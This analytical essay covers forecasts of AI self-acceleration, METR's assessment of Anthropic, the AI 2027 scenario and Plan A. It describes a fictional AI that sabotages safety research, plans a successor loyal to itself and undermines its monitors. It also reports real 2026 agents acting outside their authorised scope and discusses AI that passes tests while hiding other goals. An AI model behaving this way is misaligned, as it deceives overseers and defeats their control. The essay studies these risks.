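Even if models stopped improving, cheaper computation would eventually let small firms afford projects that only the largest AI companies can pay for now. Genewein and colleagues estimate that improvements in hardware and algorithms together cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, work that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. But cheaper computation wouldn't help with tasks that no current system can do at any price, and the arrival of superintelligence depends on those tasks.

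### Spending, chips and power

The investment factor of 2.5 comes from a decade that started with small sums. In 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending, up 77% from $410 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. That is a growth factor of about 1.8, well below 2.5, although not all of the money buys AI hardware, and Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans.

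The growth rate would have to fall further eventually. If $725 billion grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about $71 trillion in 2031, more than half of what the world economy now produces in a year. Growth of 77% a year would take it to $12.5 trillion, which is also hard to believe.

Revenue growth is a reason to expect compute to keep growing for a while, because companies with more revenue can pay for more compute. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026. Much of the increase in the growth rate comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, so the combined rate will depend on whether it can keep growing that fast at a much larger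 size.

Chip supply has grown about as fast as spending. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to late July 2026 was 106% higher than a year earlier, according to Fortune. Revenue is only a rough guide to the number of chips, because it also rises with their price.

Electricity may be harder to scale. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. If the computing power of the largest site grows at the trend rate, a factor of 3.75 a year (1.5 × 2.5), and chips do 1.4 times as much work per watt each year (an invented figure), the largest site would need about 130 gigawatts after five years. That is more than a quarter of average electricity use in the United States. A developer could spread the work over many sites but would still need about that much power in total.

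Forecasters differ on how soon such limits will matter. Genewein and colleagues think the trend might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of this decade, which would increase effective compute a thousandfold. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, expect training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly. As an invented example, a cautious forecaster could let the investment factor fall from 1.8 to 1.6, 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2 over five years. With the other two factors unchanged, effective compute would grow about 11,600-fold, which is nearly four-fifths of the trend's progress on a logarithmic scale.

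### From automated coding to superintelligence

The growth estimates above do not account for AI speeding up its own development more as it improves. The AI Futures Model adds this feedback with a three-stage simulation of software research at a leading AI company.

The first stage ends with an automated coder, an AI that can replace the company's whole coding staff. In the first version of the model, the AI Futures Project estimated when this would happen by extending the trend in METR's time horizon and guessing how long a horizon an automated coder would need. The required horizon is hard to guess. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, cut his estimate of it from three years to one in April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

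In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two more methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading company. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI doesn't help at all, so they track uplift minus 1 and assume that it doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The wait is then

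$$5 \times \log_2 \frac{20 - 1}{2 - 1} \approx 21 \text{ months},$$

which leads to about May 2028. The current uplift is very uncertain, though. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as something like a lower bound. Starting there, with the other two numbers unchanged, the wait is 44 months and the date is spring 2030.

The second stage is about research taste. An automated coder lets a company write experiments faster, while better taste makes each experiment more useful. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 100 experiments a week. Five lead to an improvement when a typical researcher picks them, and 20 when the best researcher does. These numbers are invented, but the modellers assume a difference close to fourfold.

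Taste becomes more important in this stage because of the experiment-compute bottleneck. If a project takes two weeks of coding and then two weeks of running on the laboratory's chips, an AI that codes instantly cuts it from four weeks to two. A million more copies of the AI can't shorten the remaining two weeks, so any further speedup depends on how well they choose which experiments to run. Eli Lifland, another of the modellers, thinks the bottleneck could ease because a company with almost unlimited labour would move towards research that needs fewer chips, but the model doesn't include this effect.

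The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researcher's taste and can work without people. Its length depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's taste already is and how fast that taste improves. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which the AI Futures Project cites, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste on tasks with verifiable answers. Research taste also includes deciding whether a two-year research programme is worth starting, which is much harder to score.

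The third stage, in which AI does all the research, runs until superintelligence, which the project defines by the doubled gap described earlier. Some simulations reach it within months, while in others the acceleration fades and further progress requires more chips. Very fast takeoffs are less common in the August version, because developers often have to train a new model before they can benefit from a better algorithm. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within a year, and a 60% chance within three years. His estimates are higher than the model's, partly because the model leaves out the help AI might give in designing and making chips.

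### When the speed-up sustains itself

A small model shows why the simulations differ so much. Hold the number of chips fixed. Let $S$ be software efficiency and $R$ the total research effort that has ever gone into it, and suppose that

$$S = R^{\,r}.$$

The exponent $r$ measures the returns to research: doubling cumulative research effort multiplies software efficiency by $2^r$. If AI does the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort per month also doubles.

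The time between doublings then follows in three steps:

1. To double $S$, total effort must grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$, so each doubling needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much new effort as the last.
2. After each doubling, the AI researchers supply effort twice as fast.
3. Each doubling therefore takes $2^{1/r}/2 = 2^{1/r - 1}$ times as long as the last.

When $r$ is 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much work as the one before, but the work gets done twice as fast, so the doubling takes 0.89 times as long. When $r$ is 0.8, each doubling needs 2.38 times as much work and takes 1.19 times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months, a little faster than the current trend of threefold growth a year. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient.

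| Returns to research ($r$) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 times | about 9,000 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 148 months |
| 1.0 | the same | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 38 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | 15 months |

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), put $r$ between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central estimate of about 1.2. The central estimate favours a self-sustaining speed-up, but the range includes both an explosion and a near standstill. A forecaster who enters 1.2 and reports only the resulting 38 months hides most of this uncertainty.

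The model is also too generous in assuming that research effort keeps pace with efficiency. With fixed chips, twice as many AI researchers have to share the same experiments. Suppose that doubling efficiency multiplies useful effort by only $2^a$, where $a$ is less than 1. Each doubling then takes $2^{1/r - a}$ times as long as the last, and the speed-up sustains itself only if

$$r \times a > 1.$$

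If $a$ is 0.5 (an invented value), $r$ has to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. At $r = 1.2$, ten doublings would take about 210 months instead of 38. People who disagree about whether AI research will explode may therefore be disagreeing about how much it depends on experiments.

The AI Futures Project frames the same condition as whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. If it does, progress can accelerate even without more chips or better coding. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson and Houlden rely mainly on past trends in how efficiently AI reaches a given level of performance. Those trends are easier to measure than taste, but they come from years when people did the research, so $r$ might be different once AI does it.

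Taken literally, the model with $r = 1.2$ reaches infinite efficiency after 55 months. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. Nothing physical grows without limit, and they expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S shape long before the infinite point. Nobody knows where the curve would bend, and it could be below superintelligence or far above it.

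Superintelligence is still possible if $r$ is below 1. Developers would keep buying chips and getting gains from them, so AI could reach the same level years later, at a pace that depends more on investment than on feedback.

### The forecasts and their revisions

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts three times in 2026, each time towards earlier dates.

| Published | Median or probability |
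|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder: late 2029 (Kokotajlo), 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier than April; superhuman AI researcher: 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: likely in 2027; AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks: 35–65% before 2028 |

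The change in November was larger than it looks in the table, because the new date is for a later milestone than the automated coder. Since August the forecasts have also been explicitly conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. They leave out any deliberate slowdown, so an unconditional forecast should give a later date.

The April revision came mostly from better measurements. METR's updated tests showed faster growth, and new models continued that trend, so the modellers shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. The November revision came mostly from METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, largely because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. In August, even the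 most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a factor that high by November.

They then estimated the date of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

- Extending the recent growth in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation gives late 2027.
- Extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028.
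- Keeping only those runs of the AI Futures Model in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 gives February 2027. The date moves later if the runs must also match a factor of 1.2 in May.

The agreement among these results is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of them rely on information from one company. If Anthropic's recent gains turn out to be temporary, most of the dates will move later together. The February 2027 result also comes from a model that had given less than a 4% probability to what then happened. Selecting the runs that match what happened corrects the error if the model had the wrong parameters. But the model may have had the wrong structure, in which case those runs match for the wrong reasons and their predictions for 2027 mean little. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error and reached no firm conclusion. They also warn that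 they published quickly and may have made mistakes.

Comparisons with *AI 2027* can also be confusing because they don't all measure the same things. According to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that scenario had AI speeding up software progress 1.5-fold by early 2026, followed by about a year between automated coding and superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February that measured progress was running at 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. Yet by November the project considered the real world five months ahead of the scenario. Both could be right, because the earlier comparison covered many quantities, such as benchmark scores, while the later one covered only how much AI was speeding up progress.

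### What METR found at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's results from unreleased models, its records of training compute and staffing, and its employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR would find anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible.

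The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That estimate includes three unreleased models. An earlier estimate, in the system card (Anthropic's technical report) for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 without the newest of the three.

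The estimate depends on the method and the baseline. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR acknowledges that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case Anthropic's recent pace is partly a return to normal.

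METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, writes that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps to build a better one.) Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers.

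The most dramatic evidence comes from informal Slack polls and is also the least persuasive. Employees using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave these answers very little weight because people responded quickly, and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

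When compute for experiments is limited, a company's research can speed up much less than its staff's productivity. Suppose, for illustration, that research output grows with the square root of labour when the number of chips is fixed. Labour must then become 2.9 times as productive to speed up research 1.7-fold. The 12-fold figure would imply a speed-up of about 3.5-fold, more than anything METR considered likely, so the employees are probably overestimating their gains or losing some of them elsewhere.

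Anthropic's automation index also makes progress sound faster than it is. Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. If Claude did that 26% instantly and didn't help with the rest, all the work together would take 74% as long, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. AI would have to do half of the work instantly to double the pace this way. METR's higher estimate is still consistent with the index, because Anthropic's researchers use Claude as an assistant on much of the other 74%.

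### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic has a written threshold for this kind of acceleration. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic said in its August risk report that it didn't believe it had reached that point. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the later system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, also short of a sustained doubling.

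Others now think the threshold is closer or already crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed an early-warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, concludes that Anthropic has already met it.

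An analyst can accept METR's numbers and still doubt Cotra's conclusion. The threshold compares the present rate with the fastest sustained rate before AI helped, but METR's baseline period may have been a slow one. A central estimate of 1.9 or 2 leaves little margin for error if it was.

Cotra also points out that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, if the acceleration compounds. But a company that goes from using AI for very little to using it for nearly everything gets a large one-time gain, even if $r$ is well below 1. One year of faster progress could reflect either a one-time gain or compounding. To show that the gains compound, one would need to see the pace double again after staff had already adopted AI throughout their work, with no sharp increase in chips.

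### The sceptics' case

Naam accepts that AI is impressive but argues that forecasts of imminent superintelligence rely on benchmarks much tidier than real work. OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, described earlier, show far shorter horizons than METR's trend would predict. He adds that between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than in *AI 2027* or in extrapolations of METR's chart, so the forecasts are getting further from the evidence. He uses little Anthropic data because Anthropic hasn't published equally detailed figures.

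The best reply is that Naam and METR measured different things. Naam's figures concern tasks that agents finish alone, whereas Anthropic's researchers told METR that their work advances mainly with AI's assistance. An AI assistant can double a team's pace even if it can't finish a long project unsupervised. But this reply also weakens the case for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, because that milestone requires AI to do research without people, and progress made with human help is only indirect evidence that it will.

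A small experiment supports Naam on this point. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. When the researchers repeated one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol, it did about as well. These results are what one would expect from AI that has nearly finished the first stage of the AI Futures Model but is well short of finishing the second. Two papers are a tiny sample, and Anthropic has since trained better models, so the study can't rule out rapid improvement.

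Bottlenecks are harder to judge. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion. Its view changed several times during the assessment, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. The experiment-compute bottleneck could also worsen as AI speeds up progress, from mild at twice the pace to severe at ten times.

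Even people who expect fast progress disagree about whether a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance below 50%, though not far below. He thinks people should prepare for it as a serious possibility, but objects to treating it as the baseline. His view seems to fit the evidence better than the AI Futures Project's "likely", given how much the project's November dates depend on a single heavily redacted assessment.

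New measurements should narrow the disagreement soon. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated that the ECI was growing by 15 points a year. If Anthropic's doubled pace is real and other developers match it, the best ECI score should rise by about 30 points in a year. To test whether AI is moving from assisting research to automating it, it would be more informative to repeat Kirgis and colleagues' experiment with more papers and see whether the original authors start accepting the results.

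## Assumptions about control

An analyst who accepts that AI will do all of a company's AI research by 2028 still has to decide what to assume about control. Writers use that word for three separate things:

- Reliability is whether a system does what its operators intend. Researchers usually call this alignment, and a system that pursues something else is misaligned.
- Authority is the range of actions open to a system, such as spending money, using the internet or changing its own code.
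- Direction is who gives the orders.

A scenario can assume any one of these without the others. A perfectly reliable system could serve executives who want to overthrow a government. A system that nobody trusts could do useful work if people kept it off the internet, checked its output and could switch it off. A parliament could have full legal command of a system that doesn't follow its instructions.

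The assumptions affect each other, though. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a system is unreliable and a 20% chance that the limits on its authority fail (both figures are invented). If the two are independent, the chance of both is 6%. But a misaligned system that had helped to design its own monitoring might defeat it almost every time, which would raise the chance of both to nearly 30%. Reliability also makes it more important who directs the system, because an AI that follows every order will also follow orders from a tyrant.

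### The vote in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) tells a single story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival, up to a decision about control, where it splits into two endings.

In March 2027, OpenBrain automates coding with a system called Agent-3. By September it has Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed, and its algorithms improve about 50 times as fast as they would with human researchers alone. But Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks much more than honesty, so its goals are to keep doing research and gain influence. It plans to build a successor that will serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain.

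OpenBrain's safety researchers find hints of this but no proof. Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when they add random noise to it, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Tools that examine its internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception, although they give false alarms. After someone leaks the researchers' memo to the press, the government and the company set up a joint Oversight Committee. The committee must decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4, with DeepCent only two months behind.

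The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and investigate in the slowdown ending, so two members changing their votes would reverse either result.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to serve its own goals | Researchers replace Agent-4 with systems they can understand, then with aligned ones |
| Authority | Grows quickly, while Agent-5 undermines its monitors | Stays narrow until researchers trust the systems, then grows |
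| Direction | The committee in name, Agent-5 in practice | The committee |
| Rivalry | The United States rejects China's offer of a pause | Neither country will agree to a pause, but they sign a treaty in July 2028 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Result | AI kills almost everyone in 2030 | People survive, and a small group holds enormous power |

In the slowdown, OpenBrain first cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts. Researchers then question isolated copies, whose contradictory answers give the company enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is still misaligned but has to reason in English, so people can read its plans. Safer-1 is unreliable, but it has too little authority to do much harm. It is also less capable than Agent-4, speeding up research 20-fold rather than 70-fold. Researchers compare what successive versions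 think with what they were supposed to learn, and this leads them to a training method that produces an aligned system, Safer-2. Safer-3 and the superintelligent Safer-4 follow.

The two endings of AI 2027 share the same capability path up to the committee's vote because the race ending was written first and the more hopeful one was then written from that point. Agent-4's abilities and goals, the available chips and China's position are therefore identical when the committee meets. Comparing the endings shows how much a decision about control could matter once AI has reached that level, but not whether AI will reach it in 2027 or at all.

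The vote alone doesn't explain the difference between the endings. After the slowdown begins, the President uses emergency powers to merge the leading American AI projects, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The new training method also works within about two months. If Safer-2 had been misaligned in a way that its written reasoning didn't reveal, the vote might only have postponed the disaster. A reader who doubts that alignment research can succeed that quickly should also doubt the slowdown ending, even if the committee makes the right choice.

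The result also depends on how close the rivals are. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes this assumption by giving OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each a month behind. A company with a one-month lead loses it by pausing for longer than that, unless its rivals pause too. An analyst who expects a leading company to pause should state how far ahead it is and what its rivals will do.

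### Who directs a reliable system

The slowdown ending solves the problem of reliability but leaves open the question of who should direct the AI. The committee that commands Safer-4 consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. Its members limit one another, because orders approved by the whole committee outrank those of any individual and each member can read the others' conversations with the AI. But nobody outside the committee has comparable power over its members.

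An appendix to *AI 2027* describes how someone could use reliable AI to seize power. A few insiders could secretly train the systems to be loyal to them, or a chief executive or president already at the top of the chain of command could order the AI to build successors that obeyed nobody else. Once AI ran the army and the civil service, a dictator would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who have sometimes refused to take part in coups.

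The same appendix suggests some protections. Developers could train AI to obey the law and to refuse to secretly change its successors' goals. They could also give rival groups equally good AI advisers and have many people monitor the most powerful uses. According to the appendix, the committee could plausibly hand its power back to democratic institutions eventually or keep it indefinitely. An analyst who assumes "aligned superintelligence" therefore also needs to specify whom it is aligned to.

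AI 2027 doesn't offer its slowdown ending as advice. It treats slowing down as the better choice at the vote, but doesn't endorse many of the decisions before or after it.

### What Plan A proposes

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it recommends rather than predicts. *Plan A* assumes that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030, and describes how the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, force AI companies to be more open and spread power among more companies and countries.

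The main parts of the plan are:

- An agreement between the United States and China. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as an arms control deal, under which the two countries regulate frontier AI together so that neither has to fear that the other is cutting corners.
- Transparency. AI research on legal chips takes place in the open, so outsiders can find out which methods are dangerous and object to them.
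- Limits on compute. Countries use a cap-and-trade system, in which a fixed total of permits limits growth and holders can sell the permits they don't need.
- A halt in the mid-2030s at TED-AI, the project's milestone for matching top experts. Safety researchers then have until 2040 to prepare for anything smarter.

The halt limits how clever the systems are, but their numbers keep growing. Rodriguez and Cox, in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, report that the AI population doubles once or twice a year. Over a five-year halt, the population would grow 32-fold at one doubling a year and about 1,000-fold at two. No single system would come near the AI Futures Project's doubled gap, but a large enough population of expert-level systems might meet Genewein and colleagues' research-field standard. Whether Plan A delays superintelligence to 2040 could therefore depend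 on the definition.

The plan deals with all three kinds of control. It limits authority through the halt and the permits, and uses the extra years to make AI more reliable. Openness and a larger number of companies and countries are meant to prevent direction from being concentrated among a few actors. This makes the plan more complete than *AI 2027*'s slowdown, but also more demanding, because all these arrangements have to last for years.

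### The authors' odds

Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's authors give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of those authors, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. He considers every alternative worse.

The 15% is conditional on a plan that the authors think probably won't happen, so it isn't a forecast of catastrophe. Suppose the chance of catastrophe without the plan is 40% (an invented figure). If the plan has a 20% chance of happening, the overall chance of catastrophe is

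$$0.2 \times 0.15 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.35.$$

If Plan A has a 5% chance of being adopted, the overall risk is about 39%. If it were certain to be adopted, the risk would fall to 15%. People can therefore think Plan A is unlikely but still worth working for. They might reject it if they thought the risk without it was 5%, or if they knew of a safer alternative.

### Undeclared chips

Many readers' first doubt is whether inspectors could find all the chips. If a government hid some of them, it could build superintelligence while its rival kept to the agreement.

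In a comment on thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, someone who appears to be one of the authors replied that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading laboratories had before the deal. It would also struggle to stay hidden and to get help from the legally permitted expert-level systems, because regulators would monitor how people used them.

The earlier scenario supports this reply with a rule of thumb that research speed is roughly proportional to compute, because experiments need chips. A hidden cluster with 5% of the former compute could do research roughly 5% as fast, and a project with a thirtieth of the compute would need 30 years to do what a leading laboratory used to do in one.

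That is too reassuring, since the secret project could also learn from everything the open projects published. *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. Undeclared chips seem manageable as long as superintelligence continues to need a great many chips.

### More efficient algorithms

Better algorithms could remove that condition. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the thirtyfold handicap doesn't last long:

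$$3^{3.1} \approx 30.$$

After about three years, a group with a thirtieth of the chips the leading laboratories had before the deal could train whatever those laboratories could have trained then. After six or seven years, it would need only about a thousandth as many chips as they had. Limits on compute can't remain effective until 2040 unless algorithmic progress also slows.

Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress. In online discussions, its defenders also argue that small groups are unlikely to find the important improvements. One commenter estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If that is right, limiting compute also slows the search for better algorithms. But the figure is a rough guess about past methods, and it gives little reason to rule out an entirely new method that works on modest hardware.

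Critics want governments to restrict the research itself, as would the draft treaty published alongside Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its Article IX would require each country to set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, penalise forbidden research and contain dangerous accidental discoveries.

Defenders of Plan A reply that secrecy is also dangerous. If only the US and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could run it secretly, and the agreement would be hard to maintain. Restrictions on publishing would also make it harder for the public to judge whether a system was safe. But if everything is open, a dangerous discovery reaches everyone. Neither side has a solution for an algorithm so efficient that almost anyone could use it.

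### Whether governments would agree, and keep to it

The political objection to Plan A is that it assumes unusually wise governments. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI build-out as the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, with roughly 40% of the stock market tied to it. At the United Nations, the US government has also opposed international control of AI.

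Kokotajlo and his co-authors largely concede this point when they put the odds at 5–20%. Their method, which they call "scenario scrutiny", tests a policy by working out in detail how it might operate, as Lawfare explains. They assume that governments adopt the policy and then look for ways it could fail. This is a fair defence of the scenario, but not a reason to raise the odds. They also say they would welcome scenarios for plans that are less desirable but easier to carry out.

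A weaker step than Plan A has some political support. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a statement in July called "Pacing the Frontier". The statement asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary. People who think a slowdown is unnecessary today could sign it, so signing doesn't imply support for Plan A.

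*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) disputes the common view that the United States can't slow down because it couldn't check whether China was doing the same. Inspection may be feasible, as the paper argues, but in *AI 2027* both countries develop the technical means to enforce an agreement and still fail to make one, because neither wants to be seen giving in.

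A deal that governments sign and later abandon could be worse than no deal. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that chips and expert-level AI would accumulate during the halt. If the deal then broke down, the race to superintelligence would be much faster and more dangerous than if there had been no deal.

How much this matters depends on the risk without a deal. Let $d$ be the chance of catastrophe with no deal, $h$ the chance if the deal holds and $b$ the chance if it breaks down. The plan reduces the risk only if the chance of a breakdown is below

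$$\frac{d - h}{b - h}.$$

With invented values of 10% for $d$, 5% for $h$ and 50% for $b$, the limit is 11%, so even a fairly dependable deal could do harm. If $d$ is 90%, $h$ stays at 5% and $b$ is 99%, the limit is 90%, and a deal that would probably fail is still worth trying. Two people who agree about how fragile the deal is could therefore disagree about whether to sign it.

One proposed answer is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country keeps the ability to destroy the other's AI chips. A credible threat would discourage cheating, and carrying it out if the agreement failed would destroy much of the accumulated compute, leaving little to race with. But governments would have to act on the threat in the middle of a crisis, and a false accusation of cheating could start a conflict.

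### Can people control a superintelligence at all?

Much of the disagreement about Plan A comes from different beliefs about whether superintelligence can be made reliable.

Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody could control a superintelligence built with anything like present methods. Developers cannot directly specify an AI system's goals when they train it, so the system may learn to behave well in tests while having different goals. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could escape any limits people had set, and people would get no second attempt. On this view, it hardly matters who directs the system, because it would not follow their instructions.

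*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* therefore rejects merely preparing to stop later. It argues that the situation is already out of hand and probably won't become much clearer before it is too late. Supporters of a halt acknowledge its drawbacks, including the loss of beneficial AI, of the American lead and of some protection against authoritarian abuse. The alternatives presented with Plan A include a longer halt, Plan S, which one of Plan A's authors has said might even be better than Plan A.

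The opposing view is that researchers can align AI step by step. They would use a system they understand to help check a slightly more capable one, and then repeat the process, as OpenBrain does with its Safer models. No human would have to understand the final system directly. But the method needs many successes in a row. If each step succeeds with probability $q$, and the steps are independent, a chain of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $q^n$. Ten steps at 95% each give

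$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

At 99% each, the chance that every step succeeds is about 90%. Treating the steps as independent may be too pessimistic if each aligned system makes the next step easier, or too optimistic if one hidden failure corrupts every later check. The main question is whether people would notice a failed step in time to go back. In *AI 2027*, people can do this while the systems reason in readable English, but by Safer-4 the AIs have written most of the tests and safety arguments themselves.

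Others think ordinary institutions will be enough. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread gradually, leaving time for familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and restrictions on access. They also doubt that greater intelligence automatically brings greater power. In the terms used here, they rely mainly on limiting AI systems' authority, which can work even if the systems are sometimes unreliable.

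The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes something between this and a treaty. It recommends policies that target serious and irreversible harms and would be useful even if AI never automates its own research. IFP adds that "paced" AI research might still advance much faster than research does today. Such policies are easier to adopt than Plan A because they don't require people to agree about superintelligence first.

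Ordinary institutions usually learn from accidents. Aviation became safer partly because investigators studied crashes and airlines changed their procedures. This process works for AI if the accidents are survivable and come slowly enough for regulators to respond. If AI compresses years of progress into weeks, as in *AI 2027*, a regulator that needs two years to write a rule will always be late. The case for ordinary institutions therefore depends heavily on a slow takeoff, and a scenario that combines them with a very fast takeoff needs to explain how the institutions keep up.

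### The record of 2026

Choussat and Khoja note that OpenAI and Anthropic had both experienced loss-of-control incidents by the time they endorsed the July statement. Both companies have reported that their agents acted outside their authorised scope. Both paused some of their work in response, and OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release in October because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters.

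These events are good evidence about the reliability of current systems. Developers with skilled safety teams and strong commercial reasons to avoid embarrassment couldn't ensure that their agents stayed within their limits. An analyst should no longer assume that agents will do so by default. But the reports don't give a failure rate, since that would require knowing how many times agents could have misbehaved but didn't.

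The pauses are evidence that companies still had the authority to stop training, withdraw access and hold back a product, and were sometimes willing to use it despite the drawbacks. However, the pauses lasted only weeks or months, whereas Plan A needs restraint that lasts for years.

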